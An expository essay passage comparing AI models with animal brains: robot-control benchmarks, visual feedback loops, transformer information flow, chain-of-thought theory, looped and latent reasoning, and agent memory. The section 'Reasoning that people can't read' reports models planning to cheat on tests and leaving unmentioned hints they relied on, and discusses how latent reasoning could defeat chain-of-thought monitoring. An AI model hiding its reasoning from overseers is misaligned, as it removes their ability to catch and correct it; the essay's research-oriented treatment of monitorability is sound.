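The July figure of 5.5% for direct arm control is already out of date. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved success rates above 95% on several newer versions of the same household benchmark. The model had first studied successful demonstrations and written its own notes and helper programs, and it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that even without such preparation, it beat π0.5 in all five groups of tasks when neither model had been trained for them.

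The model's main drawback is that it is slow. On one of these benchmarks, it succeeded more than 97% of the time, but each attempt took nearly an hour. On RoboDojo, the standard limits allow only 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, but the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Extra steps also do no harm in a simulation, where a failed attempt cannot break the robot.

On real robots without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a wheeled robot, it succeeded in 9 of 23 search trials. When controlling a humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one trial took over an hour. Motors can overheat during long trials, and a hard collision can trigger a safety stop that the model can't undo.

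In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on a real two-armed robot, allowing 40 actions per attempt. They divided six tasks into stages and awarded points for each stage completed. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, which mostly reflects partial progress. GPT-6 Astra graded videos of the attempts, including its own, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

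The fastest configuration of GPT-6 Astra completed one stage every 1.1 minutes, at an estimated cost of $4.51 per stage. The best model in July needed almost five minutes per stage. Leet and colleagues estimate that the top score doubled every 54 days between July and October. Scores can't keep rising at that pace for long because the scale ends at 100%, but such fast improvement makes results from early 2026 a poor guide to current models.

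Isola (2026) writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than "dedicated solutions". The RoboDojo results don't refute this, because policies like π0.5 also have to handle many different tasks. A factory machine set up to insert one kind of plug has a much easier job.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest example of a deployed AI system that senses widely and acts fast. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. The sensor set it announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, 4 lidars (which measure distance with laser light), 6 radars and several microphones. Radar directly measures how fast an object is approaching or moving away, which human eyes can't do.

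The car's software combines these signals, predicts what nearby road users will do, chooses a path and updates it many times per second. A chat model often takes 5 to 15 seconds to respond to images, which is too slow for driving, so the software runs on computers in the car and doesn't rely on a general-purpose chat model in the cloud to steer.

Apart from signals such as lights and indicators, the car uses all this sensing only to set its steering and speed. Its task is also unusually well defined, since roads have lanes and rules, and engineers can map them in advance. The car mostly has to avoid touching anything, unlike a robot hand, which has to touch objects in the right way. In many difficult situations the car can also slow down or stop, whereas a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall.

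Current AI can process data from many sensors in a fast loop if engineers design the system for one job. No comparable system can drive a car, fold washing and climb stairs, if asked to do all three. But driving systems and robot policies are becoming more alike. In June 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super, which applies a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of model also used to control robots, to driverless cars.

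### Speed, perception or spatial memory?

Pausing the simulation while the model thinks helps to separate slowness from other weaknesses. Current language models would need to be hundreds of times faster to control legs directly, and their slowness also causes failures in tasks that allow more time. In one simulated kitchen that kept running while GPT-6 Astra thought, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had burned.

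When a robot arm handles stationary objects, slowness mainly makes the work expensive, and poor perception causes more failures than slowness does. Berman and colleagues let models move a cursor over the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the household tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

Coloured distance maps and object outlines made little difference, although they contained similar information. An exact answer about one point apparently helped the models more than a richer picture did. Even with the cursor, Mythos Preview failed about two-thirds of the time, so it had other problems too.

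A robot's view also depends on where its cameras are. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a flower into a vase with one arm, the opening was out of view of the gripper's camera, and the flower ended up beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, the model pointed the free arm's camera at the opening and succeeded.

To move through a building, a robot must also keep track of its own position. Berman and colleagues added the robot's compass heading to each camera image as text, and every configuration they tested improved. On the real four-legged robot, every model failed to complete one loop around the office corridors. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned, and others treated an unfinished turn as complete, then turned again and went the wrong way.

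These are failures of both perception and memory. A model has to recognise a corridor and also combine many small movements into a reliable estimate of where it is. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* found a related weakness in a test with drones. On four of five subtasks, including detecting and following a person, Claude Fable 5 could match a baseline set by people working with coding agents. But it couldn't build an accurate three-dimensional model of the office, and on a real flight it steered the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

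Berman and colleagues deleted most of the history from the arm tests, keeping only the first 10 turns and the latest 6 or 12. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. But in most of these tasks the current image shows nearly everything the model needs, so older images add little. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would cope with the office loop if it remembered more.

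In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks that require memory, such as finding a cube after somebody has covered it and moved the containers. The model kept every sampled image and its own earlier answers in its context window, and succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes. People scored 90.5% with different, easier controls. The simulation paused for each answer, which took 18 seconds on average.

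Tracking a route is still a main difficulty for current models, while remembering events on a table no longer is, at least when the whole episode fits into the context window. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, long-distance navigation had the lowest success rate of the twelve benchmarks, and allowing the model ten times as many steps helped only a little.

Some failures come from not finding movements that the robot can make, rather than from problems with speed, perception or spatial memory. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed simple tasks that require an arm to move and rotate an object precisely at the same time. Without examples, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them. It often identified where an object should end up but didn't find movements that the arm could physically make. Faster responses would give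 it more chances to correct itself, but it would still have to learn which movements work.

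## Which feedback loops run inside a brain and inside a language model?

A robot arm that misses a cup can't correct the mistake until its controller receives the next camera image. Brains also have feedback loops inside the skull, which can change how an animal processes a sight while that processing is still under way. Bartolozzi was referring to such loops when she wrote that large models lack massive feedback toward the sensory areas, which is true of standard models. It is harder to say how much they lose without it, because they have a different loop, which runs through the text they write.

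### Feedback on the way in from the eye

Signals from the eye go first to the lateral geniculate nucleus in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From V1 they pass through areas that respond to increasingly complex features, up to whole objects. Only about 10% of the connections onto the geniculate's cells come from the retina, according to *The dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar as essential partners* (Casanova and Chalupa, 2023). Most of the others come from the visual cortex and the brainstem, although textbooks often call the geniculate a relay, which suggests that its input comes from the eye.

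The eye has more than a tenth of the influence, because connections from the retina are "drivers", which determine what makes a geniculate cell fire. Those from V1 are "modulators", which adjust the response. Feedback from V1 barely changes which part of the scene a cell responds to, but it seems to make the cell's responses more consistent and so more informative. It can also switch cells between steady firing and short bursts. Casanova and Chalupa cite an estimate that this feedback can arrive within about 50 milliseconds of an image appearing, early enough to affect a single glance.

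The Transmitter's essay on embodiment is harsher on one-way models of this pathway, calling them "mere fantasies or wishful thinking" outside very narrow contexts. A one-way model of the geniculate gets the main signal roughly right but misses the adjustments, which is a smaller failing than the essay's wording or the number of connections suggests.

Some feedback skips stages of the visual pathway. In *Parallel Streams of Direct Corticogeniculate Feedback from Mid-level Extrastriate Cortex*, Adusei, Callaway and colleagues (2024) examined the brains of three macaques that had received a modified virus in the geniculate. The virus travels backwards along nerve fibres and labels the cells that send signals to the geniculate. Labelled cells were found in all three areas they examined beyond V1. These direct connections are sparse, and nobody has established what they do. They may help explain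 blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 respond to things they say they cannot see.

Papers disagree about how much feedback runs between areas of the cortex. *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* describes the feedback network as "much denser" than the forward one, while *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* calls the two "nearly equal in density". Both are introductory remarks based on older work, but they agree that feedback is substantial. Telling the two directions apart also takes some effort. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, did it partly by checking which layers of the cortex the connecting cells sit in.

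### Loops in a fly's wiring diagram

Researchers can count the feedback loops in a fruit fly's brain using a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists now have one for the brain of a fly larva and several for adults.

*The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) maps the 3,016 neurons of a fruit fly larva's brain and about 548,000 synapses, the contact points where one neuron signals to another. The paper calls a neuron recurrent if it sends signals back to at least one of the neurons that signal to it, directly or through a short chain of others. By this test, 41% of the brain's neurons are recurrent.

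The loops are concentrated around certain types of neurons. The dopamine neurons that drive learning receive signals back from an average of 57% of the neurons they reach, compared with 1.2% for the neurons that carry sensory signals into the brain. This seems to be evidence against the idea that feedback goes mainly to the senses, but the count covers only the most common type of synapse, about two-thirds of the total, and some of the rarer types carry proportionally more feedback.

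Winding and colleagues also found that many of the neurons carrying commands out of the brain connect to other brain neurons on the way, including 37% of those that run to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. All of the dopamine neurons in the learning centre receive signals from these output neurons, directly or through other neurons. The signals are probably copies of the commands, which would let the larva relate what happens next to what it just tried to do.

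The adult fly brain is about 40 times larger. In *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 127,978 neurons and 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses each. A single group contains 93.3% of the neurons, and within it a signal could get from any neuron to any other by following connections in their proper direction. The shortest route between two neurons in this group averages 4.4 steps and is never longer than 13. Lin and colleagues note that this makes the fly brain shallow compared with artificial networks. A large language model may have several dozen layers, and signals pass through them in one direction.

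Many of the loops in the fly brain consist of just two neurons that connect to each other. If one neuron connects to another, there is a 13.8% chance that the second connects back, 858 times the chance expected if the same number of connections were scattered at random. About 61% of the neurons belong to at least one such pair. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, the chance is 37%. Lin and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between networks of such different sizes, and the fly map leaves out weak connections. Still, an animal clearly doesn't need a big brain or much sensory input to have plenty of internal feedback.

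The newest map of the fly's nervous system joins the brain to the nerve cord. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each of the fly's roughly 160,000 neurons influences the others. They found that motor neurons depend mainly on sensory neurons in the same part of the body, so a leg's movements depend mostly on what that leg senses. Longer circuits link these local loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. Robot designers use a similar arrangement, in which a slow planner directs fast servos, but the fly has many more local loops.

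Bates and colleagues calculated these influences from the wiring rather than measuring them in a living fly. Only 18% of the synapses they detected have had both ends identified so far. More generally, a wiring diagram shows where a signal could go, but not whether the animal would do worse without the loop.

### Thirty extra milliseconds

The best-known evidence on that question comes from an experiment with monkeys. Kar and colleagues (2019) showed a picture for a tenth of a second, then asked which of two objects had been in it. They tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet, a one-way image-recognition network from 2012, on 1,320 pictures. The monkeys and the network did about equally well on 149 "control" pictures, but the monkeys did much better on 266 "challenge" pictures.

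The researchers then recorded activity at 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the monkey's pathway for recognising objects. For each picture, they worked out when this activity first contained enough information to identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared for the control pictures and 145 milliseconds for the challenge pictures.

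The first signals from both kinds of picture reached these neurons at almost the same moment, so the difference must have arisen afterwards, not from slow delivery by the eye. One-way networks also predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' first responses, but less than a fifth of the variation in their later responses, between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when the answers to many of the hard pictures emerged.

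Feedback is the likely explanation, but this experiment didn't switch any feedback off. Kar and DiCarlo came closer to that in a 2021 study by temporarily silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys' recognition suffered most on the pictures that normally take longer to recognize. Together, the two studies are good evidence that monkeys use feedback even for a task as quick as recognizing an object.

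The main reason to doubt that a machine needs such loops comes from Kar and colleagues' own results. Much deeper one-way networks predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did, and so did shallower networks with loops. A loop that sends a signal through one stage three times does much the same thing as three stages in a row. An engineer can add layers to a network, but a brain has limited room for extra stages, which may be why it reuses the ones it has.

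In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) compared 15 image networks, with and without feedback loops. They used pictures altered in 16 ways that earlier studies had linked to feedback, for instance by covering 80% of the object with blobs or placing it against clutter. Larger networks did better, and at a given size the loops made no clear difference, even on the hardest pictures. Among the networks with loops, the larger ones matched the particular mistakes people make less closely. The networks were small and their loops simple, so we can infer little from the result about what cortical feedback does for a monkey, but it is evidence against the idea that a machine needs loops to recognise partly hidden objects.

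### How information moves through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, the design of stacked layers and attention described at the start. It is possible to trace exactly where information can and cannot go in one. Write h(ℓ, t) for the list of numbers that layer ℓ produces at token t. Then

h(ℓ, t) depends only on h(ℓ−1, 1), h(ℓ−1, 2), …, h(ℓ−1, t)

Each layer uses the output of the layer below for the current token and all earlier ones. It receives nothing from higher layers or later tokens. The key-value cache stores what each layer needs from earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute it.

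Take a model with 32 layers that has just processed token 5 and is about to process token 6:

| Result computed at token 5 | Where it can have an effect at token 6 |
|---|---|
| Output of layer 1 | Layer 2 and above |
| Output of layer 20 | Layer 21 and above |
| Output of layer 31 | Layer 32 only |
| Output of layer 32 (the top) | Nowhere, except through the choice of token 6 |

The connections in a language model's forward pass form a graph with no cycles, so no two units can each send signals to the other. In the fly's brain, 93.3% of the neurons form a single group in which every neuron can send signals to every other and get signals back, directly or through other neurons.

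This means that if a user sends a photograph followed by a question, the results for the photograph's tokens are fixed before the model processes the question. The question can change what later tokens draw from the photograph, but it can't make the lower layers reprocess the photograph in light of the question. Putting the question first helps in principle, because the photograph's tokens can then draw on it. In many open models, though, a separate network processes the image before the language model does, and that network never receives the question.

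### Seventeen bits

The one way back from the top to the bottom is the token itself. Suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 entries. Then a token can carry at most

log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits

The list of numbers that the top layer produces before the model selects a token can hold about 64,000 bits, like the list for an image patch. That is about 3,600 times as much as the selected token can carry back into the network. Both capacities are upper limits. A token of ordinary English carries only about 5 bits, some of them random, and the network uses less than the full 64,000 bits because small differences in those numbers often don't affect what it does next.

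The loop is quite fast, however. At 100 tokens per second, a model completes it three times in 30 milliseconds, the extra time that the monkeys' brains needed for a hard picture. Those three rounds carry at most 53 bits from the top of the model back to the bottom.

A transformer also passes other information from one token to the next, through its cache. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, whose design Meta published in 2024, has 32 layers, each of which saves 2,048 numbers per token in the cache. The total is 65,536 numbers, or about a million bits, per token, and the model can use all of them when it processes later tokens. But each time a later token uses a cached result, the information moves up at least one layer, so it can go no further after 32 layers.

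So a single pass through this model allows at most 32 steps in which each depends on the one before, however long the input is. Writing out intermediate results allows more steps. For example, a question might require the model to find out who wrote a book and then where that person was born. If the author's name emerges only at layer 28, four layers remain for finding the birthplace. Once the model has written the name as a token, all 32 layers can use it. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to 32,000 successive steps.

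People also write things down during long calculations, but they don't have to put every thought into words. Xie and Alanwar cite research on people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others believe. Their brains must carry intermediate results in some form other than sentences.

### Does writing to oneself count as recurrence?

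Van Duijn and colleagues call language models memory-less functions, while *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* treats the chain of thought as one form of recurrence. Both descriptions are defensible, and they differ partly in whether "the model" means a single pass or the whole process of generating text.

The cache, which looks like the best evidence for a lasting internal state, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software can delete it and rebuild it from the tokens alone. The model then continues as before, apart from small rounding differences, whereas nobody could restart a brain from a transcript of what its owner had said.

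On the other hand, the token loop meets this reference's definition of recurrence, because the top layer's result returns to the bottom layer and the model can build on it. The loop also resembles the fly larva's copies of its own commands, since the model takes in the token it has just produced.

Each token a language model writes affects only the tokens after it and leaves the model's earlier results unchanged. In the visual system, by contrast, feedback acts on neurons that are still processing the same image. A model can write "that was wrong" and start again, as reasoning models often do, but this is closer to a person correcting a draft than to V1 steadying the cells that feed it. Chalmers's description of this feedback through tokens as a limited form of recurrence seems about right.

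The label matters more in debates about consciousness. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that conscious sight requires feedback within the sensory areas. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives any strictly one-way network a score of zero for consciousness, and it applies to a machine's physical wiring, not the program it runs. Under either theory, a transformer's forward pass is a poor candidate for experience, and the token loop probably doesn't change that. But the question here is how well a system can act, and neither theory implies that a one-way network must be less capable. Integrated information theory explicitly allows such a network to behave just like one with loops.

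### What the loop lets a model compute

The theorists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have worked out much of what the token loop adds. A shell game with five cups illustrates why the loop matters. Someone hides a ball under one cup and then repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. A person follows the ball by updating its position in memory after each swap. A transformer that has to answer in a single pass gets the whole list of swaps at once and has a fixed number of layers in which to combine them.

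Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by a certain kind of circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. The five-cup game is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which theorists widely believe to be larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the game correctly in one pass for lists of every length.

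*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, which they presented in 2024, gives the model room to write before it answers. For an input of n tokens, the results are:

| Tokens the model may write first | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little working memory (proportional to log n) |
| In proportion to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the cup game |
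| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n |

The last row covers nearly everything that people normally regard as practical to compute. So if a transformer has enough room to write, its lack of internal feedback does not rule out any of these computations.

The theorems are about idealised transformers with unlimited context windows. Their internal numbers can become slowly more precise as the input grows, and their attention can average exactly over several equally relevant tokens. The results with longer chains also assume a slight change to a standard component. The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

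The negative result is less limiting in practice than it first appears. Any two swaps or rearrangements of the cups combine into a single rearrangement, so a network can combine 1,024 swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 10 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve such problems without writing out intermediate steps. For inputs of realistic length, a few dozen layers could be enough.

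None of this accounts for how long the reasoning takes. At 100 tokens per second, a problem that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 seconds, which is fast enough for writing a proof but far too slow for recovering from a stumble.

### Designs with more internal feedback

A state-space model replaces some or all of the attention with a running summary. In the simplest version, each layer keeps a state s and updates it at every token x:

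sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

A and B are grids of numbers that determine how much of the old state to keep and how to add the new token. The state has a fixed size, while a cache grows with the input, so a long input takes much less memory. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, A and B effectively change with the token, which lets the model keep some information and drop the rest. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who introduced Mamba in 2023, reported that a version with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

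Engineers call these models recurrent because each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token. From there the information only moves upwards, so the top layer's result can reach the bottom layer only through a token. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar designs have the same limit as transformers, so they can't reliably follow the cups either.

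The reason lies in how developers train them. The update above is simple enough that hardware can work out many steps at once, as with the pairs of swaps. An older type of recurrent network applies a more complicated function at each step, so it has to finish one token before it starts the next. It can follow the cups with a single layer, but it is very slow to train on trillions of tokens. Developers gave up some serial computation to make training faster, and the chain of thought restores it when the model is in use. Researchers have since found richer updates that can follow the cups and still run largely in parallel.

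A fixed-size state also loses information, which makes it bad at repeating a long passage exactly. Designers therefore often combine fixed-state layers with attention layers. Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models and found that a hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat a pure transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

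Looped transformers send the whole list of numbers from a higher layer back into a lower one and run the same layers again before choosing a token. This is feedback in the full sense, through a path thousands of times wider than a token. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers: two at the start, four in the middle that can repeat, and two at the end. With 32 repetitions, a signal crosses 132 layers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from almost nothing with one repetition to roughly 35–42% with 32, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. Ordinary models of similar size already did much better, but they had trained on far more text.

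Ouro, another family of looped models from 2025, was a fairer test of looping. Its developers trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens and ran its layers four times for each token. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored about 79% on GSM8K, against 73% for a conventional Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Looping helped the model combine the facts it had but not store more of them, as one would expect from extra steps without extra weights. It saves more memory than computation, since four runs through the layers take about four times as much computation as one.

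A third approach keeps the chain of thought but drops the words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues took the top layer's list of numbers and fed it straight back in as the next input, with no token in between. They called the method Coconut and tried it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. These are the percentages of correct answers:

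| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Chain of thought in words | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Continuous chain of thought | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same gradual training, but no chain at all | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Most of the gain on the logic puzzles came from the training. A model with no loop (bottom row) did almost as well as the one with the wide loop after going through the same training schedule, in which the researchers gradually removed the written steps. On the mathematics problems, the loop added 12.5 points, but writing out the steps in ordinary words helped more.

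Xie and Alanwar conclude in their 2026 review that models reasoning in continuous vectors or in images beat verbal chains of thought on several tasks. The Coconut results give reason to check, for each task, whether the feedback or the training made the difference, but those results are old and come from a tiny model. Work continued into 2026 with *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, but no published comparison of this kind has shown that a wider loop helps at the scale of a leading model.

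Of these designs, mixtures of attention with state-space or similar layers are the most widely used in practice. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 include Mamba layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a related kind of running summary in most of its layers. Judging by published designs, looped and continuous-vector models are still mainly research systems, although Ouro's weights are public. The chain of thought is the only loop that is certain to be in use everywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how their leading models work inside, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them already uses some form of looping.

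### Reasoning that people can't read

The narrow loop has one great advantage: it consists of words. A developer can read a chain of thought and may find that a model is planning to cheat on a test before it does so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and a large group of researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this ability to monitor models a fragile opportunity and lists reasoning in continuous vectors among the things that could end it.

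A model's written reasoning is still far from a complete record of how it reaches an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether the models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had relied on it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Those models are old, but caution is still warranted because a model can do a good deal of computation within its layers without writing any of it down.

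Xie and Alanwar argue that a model should use language to communicate with people, not to reason internally, and they accept that this means losing the ability to audit its reasoning. On the evidence so far, that is a large loss for a modest gain. Anyone who can read can follow a sentence, but researchers need special tools to decode even part of the information in a vector of 4,000 numbers, and they have to build and check those tools for each model.

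## What does a model retain from one moment or session to the next?

Chalmers wrote in 2023 that language models lack persistent internal states, and Iacoboni has since made a similar criticism. Whether they are right depends on how long a state has to last to count as persistent. Animals and AI systems both keep some information for seconds, some for hours or days, and some for life, using a different mechanism for each duration.

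### Seconds

Animals keep information for a few seconds mainly by keeping neurons active. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) describe the cells that track which way an animal's head is pointing. These cells work as if they were arranged in a ring, with activity concentrated at one place on it. The activity moves around the ring as the animal turns and stays in place when the animal is still. The animal therefore has an estimate of its heading even in the dark, although small errors build up until it sees a landmark.

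An animal's goals influence what stays active in its working memory, and new input easily displaces what is there. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and someone interrupted while dialling an unfamiliar number will probably have to look it up again.

A model's key-value cache, which carries earlier results forward to later tokens, doesn't fade as a conversation gets longer. It holds a phone number from the start of the conversation as precisely after 100,000 tokens as it did at first. The software that runs the model determines how long to keep the cache, and can rebuild it from the text at any time. Over longer periods, what the model retains therefore depends on which text the system keeps.

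### Hours

Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. It holds far more than human working memory, but the model's accuracy and recall decline as it fills up, a problem engineers call context rot. If the model reaches the limit while writing, it stops.

To avoid this, developers use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary, but the developer decides when, either by requesting it or by setting a number of tokens that triggers it. The developer can also keep the latest messages word for word and tell Claude what the summary should include. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a cruder method, which deletes old tool results or old reasoning by a fixed rule, without summarising them.

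OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next stretch of work. OpenAI says the item isn't meant to be human-readable. Developers can keep their own copy of the conversation, but they can't check what the model has carried over from it.

A summary is useful only if the model judges well what will matter later. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that later models are better at choosing what to keep.

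### Days

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes a job that took an agent several days. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts patterns in the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The new program's results had to match those of an established one, CLASS, to within 0.1%.

The agent relied on two text files. CLAUDE.md contained the project's plan and rules, which the agent could revise. CHANGELOG.md was a log of finished work, accuracy figures and failed approaches. A typical entry might record that one method of solving the equations, Tsit5, had failed and that the agent had switched to another, Kvaerno5. Without that entry, the agent could easily waste time trying Tsit5 again in a later session.

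Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains what its coding agent, Claude Code, currently keeps after compaction. For a project like this one, the rules work out as follows:

| Information | What the agent has after compaction |
|---|---|
| Plan and rules in the main CLAUDE.md file | All of it, because the software loads the file again |
| Notes Claude wrote for itself in earlier sessions | The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, which the software also reloads |
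| The user's requests, past errors and their fixes, unfinished tasks | A short version in the summary |
| Code it has read and test results | Important snippets in the summary; for the rest, it must open the files or run the tests again |
| Its earlier reasoning | Only the conclusions that reached the summary or a file |
| The progress log and older versions of the code | Only what the summary mentions, until it opens them |
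| Rules that apply only to certain files | Nothing, until it reads one of those files again |

The summary doesn't carry over to the next session either. Anthropic says each session starts with a fresh context window, into which the software loads CLAUDE.md and Claude's own notes. The agent can recover anything else from the previous days only by opening the right file.

The model therefore has to write things down before it loses them. When a developer turns on the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it automatically instructs Claude to check its notes first and to assume its context could disappear at any moment. According to *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's testing program Inspect can warn a model to save its notes before compaction, which starts by default when the window is 90% full. The model chooses what to write, but the developer's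 software stores the files and can limit or delete them. People can read and correct these files, which they can't do with an animal's memories.

In a few days, the cosmology agent got its main outputs to within 1% of CLASS's, though not in every situation. Mishra-Sharma says that its testing had gaps and that it spent hours on bugs a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Those are failures of judgement or expertise that better notes might not have prevented.

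Memory was a more serious problem for the dozens of Claude agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could look up what the others had proved and what was still missing.

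The tree kept a better record of results than of the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude had to reread one finished part of the proof to work out which of the mathematician Barry Mazur's arguments it had followed. Dozens of agents had shared the work, so the agent that reread that part may never have known which argument it used.

Agents without good shared notes can relearn the same thing many times. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) examined 107 sessions in which agents worked on one software project. In 59 of them, an agent had to discover the same requirement for building the code. Dolezal's company, Dosu, sells shared memory for agents, so it has an interest in the problem. Some of the pages in its own shared memory gave wrong file locations, and one cited a source that didn't support its claim.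 An agent that trusts a wrong note can repeat an error in every session until somebody corrects the note.

### A lifetime

Animals learn throughout their lives by changing the synapses between their neurons. Language models learn in a comparable way during training, by changing their weights, but developers normally stop this training before releasing a model. If a user then teaches the model something new, the model retains it only while the text containing it remains in the model's context.

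Simply continuing the training during use runs into a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In basic form, each step of training changes the weights, w, like this:

w ← w − η ∇L_new(w)

L_new is the model's error on the new material, ∇L_new is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The step reduces this error, but nothing in the formula protects what the model learned earlier. Each weight contributes to many abilities, so a change that helps with one fact can damage others. Developers avoid this in the original training by mixing all kinds of material, which is harder when new information arrives in whatever order users provide it.

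One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind added a penalty to the error:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring holding each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. With this penalty, a single network could learn several Atari games in succession, although it scored lower than separate networks trained on one game each.

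Another remedy is to change very few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts in three ways, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before:

| What the training changed | Drop in score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) | 71% |
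| Only the memory slots most specific to the new facts | 11% |

The third method taught the model as much as the other two did, so severe forgetting isn't inevitable. But this was a small model learning isolated facts, which is much easier than learning a new skill over months.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, had a model write notes on a passage and then trained the model on those notes. Without the passage in its prompt, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it was trained on more new ones.

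Some experimental models change part of their weights while reading and discard the changes afterwards. These temporary weights do the job of a context window, so the model doesn't learn permanently from what it reads. Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues built one with 3 billion parameters in 2025. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a comparable transformer and predicted the text about as well, but it was much worse at retrieving specific details.

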